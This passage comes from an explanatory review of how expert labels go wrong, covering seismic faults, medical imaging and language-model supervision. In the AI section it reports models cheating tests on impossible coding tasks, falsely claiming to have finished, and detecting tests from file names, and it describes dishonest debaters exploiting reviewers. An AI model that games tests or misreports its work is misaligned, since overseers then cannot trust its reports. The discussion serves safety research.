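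Simulated labels contain no careless errors and do not depend on an interpreter's judgment about which faults to mark. However, the people who wrote the program chose the geology. In the 2019 version, every fault was flat, and faults could not lie too close together. Wu, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Building realistic structure models to train convolutional neural networks*, added curved faults but set sideways movement to zero because it is often hard to see. The participants in the 2007 experiment also overlooked sideways movement. Both programs add faults after all the layers are in place, so they would not produce the structure in the 2007 image, where new sediment settled between two movements on the same fault.

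Swaminadhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFWI3D*, show how much the choice of simulator matters. Their simulator includes curved faults and sets of faults that cross each other. They trained identical networks on 200 images from each collection and tested both on 20 new images of each kind:

| Training images | F1 on new FaultSeg3D images | F1 on new GeoFWI3D images |
|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.79 | 0.30 |
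| GeoFWI3D | 0.41 | 0.78 |

On the GeoFWI3D images, the network trained on FaultSeg3D found only 22% of the fault area. Swaminadhan and colleagues blame the lack of crossing faults in its training data. That is probably part of the reason, but the other network also lost almost half its score on the simpler faults. The two programs turn rock into images differently, and each network may have learned the style of the program that made its training images.

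The gap between simulated and real rock can be even larger. In the benchmark by Quesada and colleagues, a network trained only on FaultSeg3D had an overlap score of 0.42 on new simulated images, 0.16 on the North Sea survey and 0.04 on the Australian one. The two real surveys have only expert labels, so some of the network's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Further training on the North Sea expert's labels raised the score on that survey to 0.38, slightly above the 0.33 of a network trained without simulated data. Training on simulated images gave no such advantage on the Australian survey.

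### Undoing the deformation, and drilling

Restoring a section to its undeformed state can expose an error even when the whole panel agrees. Suppose five interpreters draw the same faults through two layers, both deposited before the faulting. When software undoes the faulting, the pieces of the upper layer add up to 10 kilometres and those of the lower layer to 11.5. If no rock flowed or moved into or out of the section, the lengths should match, so all five interpreters must have made a mistake, such as leaving out a fault.

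Bond told CSEG Recorder that companies use restoration software only when they already suspect a problem, although it often leads them to revise their models. Other checks need only a careful look. Movement along a fault should not vary erratically with depth, and neighbouring sections should not imply very different amounts of stretching unless something between them accounts for the change. Bond suggests using such tests to narrow down a set of interpretations by different people.

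When several interpretations pass these checks, choosing between them takes new evidence, usually from a borehole.

Geologists have disagreed about what formed Silverpit, a round structure beneath the North Sea. Those who found it in seismic data in 2002 proposed an asteroid or comet impact, while others attributed it to salt moving away underneath or to volcanic activity. Riddle reports in *Silverpit "not crater"* that the audience at a 2009 Geological Society debate voted overwhelmingly against an impact, and also remarks that science is not a democracy. According to *The silver bullet for Silverpit crater*, most of the voters were petroleum geologists, and there was little motivation to study the structure afterwards.

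Nicholson, de Jonge-Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple lines of evidence for a hypervelocity impact origin*, examined new seismic data and rock fragments from a well about 3 kilometres from the crater's centre. Two mineral grains contained microscopic bands that form only under shock pressures that no process on Earth other than an impact produces. The new seismic images also confirmed an uplift in the middle of the crater, which sceptics had dismissed as a flaw in the data where several surveys met. Two grains are a small sample, and someone has to recognise the bands under a microscope. But the bands are there whether or not a geologist favours the salt explanation, so they provide evidence that another vote among experts could not.

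Wells are a selective check on labels because companies usually drill where interpreters expect oil or gas. Drilling therefore shows when a promising label was wrong, but rarely tests a discouraging one.

### Training on what patients report

In medicine, a model can learn from patients' own reports. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained one this way on knee X-rays of American patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists grade the disease from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which had suggested causes outside the knee, such as stress.

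Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict each patient's pain score, which runs from 0 to 100, from the X-ray. They used 25,049 X-rays for training and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. They then compared how much of the difference in pain between groups the radiologists' grade and the network's prediction could each explain:

| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by network |
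|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the grade leaves out. Radiologists could apply the grade perfectly and always agree with one another without recording those signs. A larger panel would not have helped, because the limitation was in the scale.

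The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so predicting pain from signs of race in the X-ray is unlikely to explain the whole result. The mix of patients in training also mattered. Networks trained on diverse sets explained an average of 4.9 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large set without Black patients.

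Even so, the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not tell which features it used. The team also still used the expert labels, training the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had scored, which helped steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

### Training on later cancer

For cancer, the clearest test would be to train the same network twice on the same images, once on experts' grades and once on the patients' outcomes. No published study seems to have done this, but some have tested whether models trained on outcomes add any information to experts' grades.

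*Harnessing machine learning to predict prostate cancer survival* describes a model that uses tissue from removed prostates to predict how soon a blood test will show that the cancer has returned. In 204 patients from another hospital, the rate of recurrence tripled with each one-point rise in the model's score, after allowing for the pathologists' grade, the tumour's stage and other known risks. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.10 to 8.29, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) also found that a model trained on recurrence added information to a standard score based on surgical, pathological and clinical findings.

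In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), a model assigned grades on the scale pathologists use. Patients in its highest grade group died of prostate cancer at roughly five to seven times the rate of those in the lowest. The study had no comparable patient-level grades from pathologists, so it could not show whether pathologists' grades would have predicted the deaths better than the model's.

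Outcomes can also separate cases that experts labelled the same. *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI* used only biopsies without suspicious findings, and labelled each one by whether the patient was later diagnosed with prostate cancer. A model trained on the original readings could not have learned to distinguish these biopsies, because every label would have been "benign".

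Mammography models can likewise learn from images taken years before a diagnosis. *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* lists several that predict cancer over about five years. Mirai, the best known, had an AUC of 0.79, and others, tested on different groups of women, ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. Models can also predict risk from signs that software already looks for when detecting tumours. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that adding such signs to breast density and other risk factors raised the AUC for predicting cancer over three years from 0.64 to 0.71. It cautions that features chosen to find existing tumours may not capture everything that predicts a future one.

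### Molecular tests for borderline moles

A molecular test measures something a pathologist cannot see on an ordinary slide, such as mutations or gene activity. It could therefore help with growths that are hard to classify as moles or melanomas. Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres (2021), in *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, explain how a result should change a doctor's mind:

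odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the test's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. A test that detects 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 9% of moles has a ratio of 10. If a growth had even odds of being melanoma before the test, a positive result would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

Elder noted that researchers have mostly judged these tests against expert diagnoses, so the 91% is only the probability that a panel would call the growth melanoma. Deacon and colleagues point out that even a perfect test would probably fail validation if the expert diagnoses were unreliable enough. Using only clear-cut growths would avoid this problem but would not show whether the test helps with doubtful ones.

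Following patients would be a better way to validate the tests, but it requires large studies. Deacon and colleagues cite an estimate that a randomised trial measuring how much gene-activity tests add to prognosis would need 1,000 to 9,000 patients. At the time of their review, no melanoma test had been through a large, independent trial of this kind with long follow-up.

### Problems with outcomes as labels

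*A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* notes that giving an invasive or risky test to apparently healthy people is neither practical nor ethical, so doctors do not investigate everyone. Suppose 40 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and radiologists flag 100 women, including 30 of the 40. If only the flagged women have biopsies, the records show 30 cancers. The radiologists seem to have found 100% of cancers when they found 75%, and the ten women whose cancers they missed would count as healthy in a training set. Following all 1,000 women for several years would reveal most of the missed cancers, but some of the cancers found this way might have started after the mammogram.

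Treatment also changes the outcome. If surgeons remove every obvious melanoma early and the patients survive, a model trained on survival alone could learn that obvious melanomas are harmless. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying patients whose doctors are deliberately delaying treatment. Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal outcome prediction of prostate cancer patients on active surveillance*, trained a model on biopsy slides from men with low-grade cancer who were having regular check-ups instead of immediate treatment. But doctors choose this approach for cancers that look less dangerous, so such a model may not work on cancers that look more dangerous.

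An outcome may also depend on things the expert was not asked to judge. A knee can hurt for reasons that no X-ray shows, and a patient with a dangerous melanoma can die of heart disease first.

Some outcomes are themselves expert opinions. In the study of benign prostate biopsies, "later cancer" means that a pathologist later diagnosed cancer. If pathologists diagnose harmless growths as cancer, a model trained on later diagnoses will learn to predict those growths too. Blood test results and deaths depend much less on how someone reads a slide.

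### A small set of checked cases

Outside evidence is usually too scarce to label a whole training set. But a few hundred checked cases can show how often a panel agrees on a wrong answer. A project could do this in five steps:

1. Have several experts label the full set independently, and keep every vote.
2. Draw one random sample from the cases on which they agreed and another from those on which they split.
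3. Get outside evidence on every sampled case, and hide the panel's labels from anyone who has to interpret that evidence.
4. Calculate the error rate in each sample and apply it to the full set.
5. Look for features that the wrong labels have in common.

Suppose five pathologists label 10,000 biopsies, and the project checks 500 of them:

| Panel's votes | Biopsies in full set | Biopsies checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in full set |
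|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 8,500 | 300 | 18 (6%) | 510 |
| Split | 1,500 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 450 |

More than half the estimated errors are in the unanimous cases, which ordinary adjudication would never have covered. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* warns about a similar shortcut in medical testing. Researchers sometimes retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree, which biases estimates of accuracy.

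The 18 unanimous mistakes are also strong evidence of shared error. Even if each pathologist were wrong on 20% of biopsies, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of them (0.2⁵) if their errors were independent. If 15 of the 18 turned out to be the same kind of harmless growth, the project team would know what to relabel.

A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3–9%. It could also miss a rare problem, since a growth that makes up 1% of biopsies would appear only about three times. The project should check extra cases of any kind it suspects is a problem, and allow for the extra sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

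The project should keep the checked cases out of training so that it can use them to score the model. When the panel's error rates are known, formulas can correct a score measured against the panel's labels, but the simplest formulas assume that the model and the panel make mistakes independently. A model trained on the panel's labels will probably repeat many of the panel's mistakes, so scoring it directly on the checked cases is safer.

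The outside evidence can contain errors, but they should have different causes from the panel's. A seismic project could mix simulated sections in with the real ones without telling the interpreters, or withhold some well results from them. A screening programme could use cancer records for all the women it examined, including those it cleared. Pathology is harder, because long follow-up can reveal missed melanomas but not the harmless moles that a panel called melanoma.

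## Supervising language models through expert judgement

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often have no equivalent of a borehole or biopsy to check an answer against, so they rely on experts. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores.

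Experts can also write an answer key for questions with a single right answer, or criteria for a good answer to other questions. In HealthBench, a test of health advice, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides whether the answer meets it. Doctors are too slow and expensive to grade every answer, so another language model usually does the grading, after developers have compared its grades with doctors' grades. HealthBench's AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another (55–75% of the time).

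### Where doctors disagree about chatbot answers

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physicians' judgements from HealthBench's comparison of AI and human grades. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one chatbot answer with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. Stable differences between physicians explained very little of the variation in the judgements, and 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained after also accounting for the criterion.

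Choosing different physicians would probably not have reduced disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly. A model that used the full wording of the question, answer and criterion predicted disputes no better than chance.

Missing information made more difference. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

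| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the last row as in the first. The sorting explains little of the overall variation in disagreement, but it may matter more in practice than that suggests. If clearer questions reduced the last row's disagreement rate from 28.0% to 13.2%, physicians would disagree on about 13% of these cases overall instead of 19%, which would remove nearly a third of the disputes. This assumes the missing information caused the extra disputes, which the analysis cannot prove.

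Doctors can disagree about whether they have enough information to judge a case. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists judged whether a proposed treatment was suitable in 50 invented lung cancer cases, many of them deliberately difficult. They disagreed on 16, and seven of those disagreements concerned missing facts. One oncologist would not judge a treatment without knowing the patient's general fitness and earlier treatments, while the other accepted the available genetic evidence. Either the missing facts or a rule for judging cases without them might have settled these disagreements.

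The HealthBench analysis can't detect an error that all the physicians grading a case make. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. If both approved an answer that recommended a dangerous dose, the case would count as one on which physicians agreed. This could realistically happen, because the adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study found many errors that the first readers of the chatbot answers had missed.

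### Errors in expert answer keys

An answer key can be wrong, just as a doctor's opinion can, even though it may seem more objective. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the best-known tests of language models, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. HLE has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

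*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba, which had not made the test, checked all the questions. Outside experts examined each question, answer and worked solution, and several language models tried each question eight times. The team's experts then decided which questions were sound. Two groups of experts independently proposed repairs for the others, and the team's experts chose the final version of each.

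They found 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This does not mean that 1,143 answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. These are some of the results on questions without images:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
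| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

(The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the team changed.)

The faulty questions made every model look worse but hardly changed the ranking. Language models had helped to find errors and suggest repairs, so some of the improvement could come from anchoring. If their suggestions influenced the experts, the new answer key would be closer to what models tend to answer, whether or not those answers were right.

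Some revisions are debatable. In one technique, a language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original key put the rate slightly below 100%, because different hardware routines produce tiny numerical differences. The revised key puts it at exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer.

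The kind of problem also varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were wrong. In engineering, the humanities and social science, the team could neither confirm nor refute most of the answers.

A second expert reviewer can miss the same errors as the first. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, each reviewed by expert mathematicians before release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the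 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. The set had grown since 2024, so the 2024 and 2026 error rates do not cover exactly the same problems, but the difference is large enough to reduce confidence in the second reviews.

Selecting questions for difficulty can increase the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. A model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and never matches a wrong key. Keeping only the questions where the model's answer differs from the key leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%.

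An automatic grader does not remove these errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a ranking of language models that uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the exam. A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the key. Even an accurate grader will mark a correct answer wrong if the key is wrong.

### Training on split preferences

Experts may also disagree about which of two answers is better even when neither contains a mistake. One doctor may want a chatbot to send everyone with mild chest pain to hospital, while another may worry more about alarming patients needlessly.

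Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 60% of doctors prefer A, the training loss is lowest when the formula gives 0.6, which means a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer A, the difference is about 2.2. The reward model therefore treats a close split as a small difference in quality. It would learn the same scores from doctors who all prefer A but choose B by mistake 40% of the time.

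The next stage of training can turn a narrow majority into a near-certain choice. Developers usually reward high-scoring answers but add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. At the best balance between the two, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. With a score difference of 0.41, the odds in favour of A become about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give A 60% of the time, in line with the doctors. But if 90% of doctors rejected an answer, the model would still give that answer one time in ten.

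Choosing A almost every time makes sense if the doctors who preferred B misread the question. But if they preferred B because they were more worried about false alarms, their view is almost always ignored even though 40% of their profession shares it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the votes alone.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences, offers a way to think about the second case. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such decisions arise throughout an AI system's development, including when developers choose labels and training objectives. People affected by the system have legitimate interests in those decisions even if they never label anything. Patients, for example, might have views on how many false alarms are acceptable. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic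 process to decide how much weight each group should get, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

They connect these decisions to several kinds of voting problem. In epistemic voting, votes are evidence about a correct answer, as in Condorcet's theorem. Portioning divides something among the options according to people's preferences. A developer could apply portioning by including both cautious and reassuring answers in the training examples.

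A rule that is fair for combining people's values can be harmful when applied to facts. A common requirement in social choice theory is that a group must not choose B if everyone prefers A to B. This is hard to object to on questions of taste or risk, but on a factual question it forces the group to adopt any mistake that all its members share.

Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments, so their work does not show how well a language model trained this way would perform. Jury learning and NUTMEG, the 2025 method that separates careless labels from differences between groups, suggest practical ways to keep minority views. A developer could train a separate reward model for each group of raters and then decide openly how to combine them. But raters would first need to explain their answers, or the developer could protect a misconception as if it were a value.

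### When training favours errors that reviewers miss

When reviewers disagree, developers at least know that something may be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about work that reviewers approve. Their paper for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examines plans to have AI agents do much of the research on keeping more powerful AI systems safe.

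That research includes many judgements without a clear test of success, such as how well results from a small model apply to a larger one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors in some of these judgements. If developers train an agent to win reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will mostly be those that reviewers tend to miss.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half of them easy to notice and half hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and training removes exactly the errors they catch:

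| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-notice errors | 50 | 5 |
| Hard-to-notice errors | 50 | 45 |
| Share of remaining errors that a new review would catch | 50% | 18% |

The agent makes half as many errors as before, so training has helped. But a review that finds no errors is now much weaker evidence that the work is correct. The outcome would be worse if training also added hidden errors, for example because reviewers favour a confident but unsupported conclusion over a cautious one.

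Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. An AI agent might make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model detect the test. Agents can also produce research faster than people can check it.

Even correct papers could add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 10% if the papers all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Agents that share training data or were trained with the same reward model are particularly likely to share assumptions.

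In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues support their case with argument rather than an experiment, though they cite worrying behaviour in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Developers noticed these failures, so they are evidence that models take shortcuts, but not that training leaves mainly hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on tasks that are harder to check.

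### How far the comparison with images holds

The causes of shared error in image reading also affect judgements of text. Doctors who learned the same outdated treatment may all approve of a chatbot that recommends it. Raters can also anchor on the model's answer, because they usually read it before forming their own. Radiologists were much less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong, and a fluent answer that gives reasons could be at least as persuasive as a score on a mammogram.

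The main difference from medical and seismic interpretation is that a language model's answers change in response to experts' ratings, whereas a tumour does not become harder to see because radiologists missed it last year. A weakness in the experts' judgement that affects few ratings at first could therefore matter more as training goes on. Measurements of expert error on ordinary answers may underestimate the error on answers that developers have optimised for approval.

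Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models that scored higher for directness tended to score lower for correctness (correlation −0.46). They asked 15 models 737 legal questions that required a written answer, and AI graders scored how directly each answer addressed the question and how well it matched an expert's reference answer. Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest for directness, at 0.82 out of 1, but only 0.34 for correctness. Raters who rewarded directness would have favoured some of the less accurate models.

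A language model may also be more expert than the person rating it. AISI's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, starts from this possibility and examines how less expert people could still train the model to give good answers. The model's expertise can help as well as harm; the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, for example, found errors that mathematicians had missed. But when a model's answer conflicts with the rater's judgement, someone still has to work out which is right, and preference training normally assumes the rater's judgement is.

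Feedback is often weaker too. A screening programme can find out years later which women developed cancer. But someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually leaves without reporting the outcome, so the doctor who rated that kind of answer never learns what happened. Feedback is better for computer code, which can be tested, and for mathematical proofs that software can check.

Text is also easier to clarify. The writer of a test question can often supply a patient's age or explain an ambiguous phrase, whereas adding detail to a blurred seismic image requires a new survey. The HealthBench results suggest that clarifying questions in this way would remove some disputes, but it would not correct mistaken beliefs the doctors already held.

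### AI graders that make the same mistakes

A project could replace a panel of doctors with a panel of language models, but the models may have learned the same mistakes. Manrique and colleagues measured this on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models answered questions rather than grading answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI graders.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
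|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |

If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. In fact, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had only three wrong options, so some overlap would happen by chance, but 87% is high.

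Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues, so their conclusion that it does not help is too strong. It would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But a set of questions with reliable answers is enough to identify the best model, and adding weaker models to the vote then makes the result worse. Formulas for effective panel size apply to these models as they do to doctors.

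Some of the shared errors came from the questions, so when every model's answer differs from the key, the key should be checked as well as the models. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to an official document that the models were not given, and another concerned a recent court ruling that was probably missing from their training data. One answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)" after several rounds of expert review. All 15 models also wrongly answered a question about when the law begins to protect life, on which legal doctrine is contested.

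The written answers provide more direct evidence about grading. Two models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, graded 11,055 of them against the experts' reference answers. A separate AI grader and a group of legal experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, ranked the models in much the same order (correlations above 0.88). GLM 5.2 was also one of the models tested, but it came only fifth for correctness, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers. These results support using AI graders to rank models, but they are weaker evidence about individual grades, and a mistake in a reference answer could lead every AI grader that used it to the wrong grade.

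AI graders can also fail on the same borderline cases. Ashrafi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to judge treatments in 500 invented lung cancer cases, using four sets of instructions for each model. In 60 cases the correct label was "partially supported", meaning that the treatment suited the tumour but an oncologist should review it because of the patient's condition. The eight versions missed between 83% and 100% of these cases. The most accurate version overall missed all 60, labelling 31 "supported" and 29 "unsupported", but still scored 90 out of 100 on the study's measure of safety. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. A vote among the eight versions would probably have almost eliminated the middle category, much as a yes-or-no label leaves out a radiologist's doubt.

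Greater consistency can make AI graders look better than they are. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical test in which a panel of language models scored slightly higher than clinicians for reliability, 0.47 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. They think the models probably contradicted themselves less, which doesn't show that their judgement was better.

### Proposed remedies

AISI's agenda suggests giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several opinions, letting raters discuss the answers, allowing them more time and giving them AI assistance. It presents these as research questions and reports no results. The earlier studies give reason for caution about several of these methods. Confidence was only a rough guide to accuracy. Discussion helped retina specialists but led geologists to follow an influential colleague. More time did not help seismic interpreters, and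 AI suggestions sometimes misled radiologists.

Another proposal is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that people can judge a criticism more easily than they can find the flaw unaided. In experiments from 2020 that AISI describes, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The researchers proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but a later experiment with human debaters did not use it. A newer form of debate, designed to deal with the long arguments, had not been tested when AISI wrote its agenda.

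Bowkis and colleagues see further problems with methods that divide a hard judgement into easier parts. Experts will still disagree about some of the parts, and someone has to combine the results without treating related pieces of evidence as independent. The researchers also discuss training agents on tasks that people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people cannot check. Developers would need some way of checking the harder tasks to find out whether it had carried over.

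They therefore suggest practising on cases where someone knows the answer. Non-experts could supervise a model on problems that are hard for them but easy for a specialist, who would mark the results. Models could also work on research questions that scientists had already answered, if the answers were published after the models' training data ended. In another test, one team would hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team would look for them with AI help. These tests would measure the errors that reviewers miss, which agreement between reviewers cannot measure. But planted errors may be easier to find than those that remain after training, so a good result would not prove that the method worked on real research.

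Such tests should also match the conditions of real review. AISI notes that someone checking AI systems for dangerous behaviour would see almost only harmless work, which makes it hard to stay alert. Radiologists face the same difficulty in screening, where cancer is rare. If half the papers in a trial contained planted errors, reviewers could look more reliable than they would be in practice.

The best-supported remedy so far is to have AI search expert answer keys for errors and have experts confirm what it finds. On FrontierMath, this led to many more corrections than earlier human reviews had suggested were needed. It worked in mathematics, where experts can usually check a specific objection. On HLE, a similar process left 689 questions unresolved.

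For medical advice, a cheaper first step would be to supply missing context and ask some doctors to grade the same answers twice. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the unexplained 81.8% came from doctors contradicting themselves. They rank repeat grading as the highest priority for further work. Averaging more grades would help if doctors often changed their minds, but if they mostly repeated their first judgement, developers would need to ask them for their reasons.
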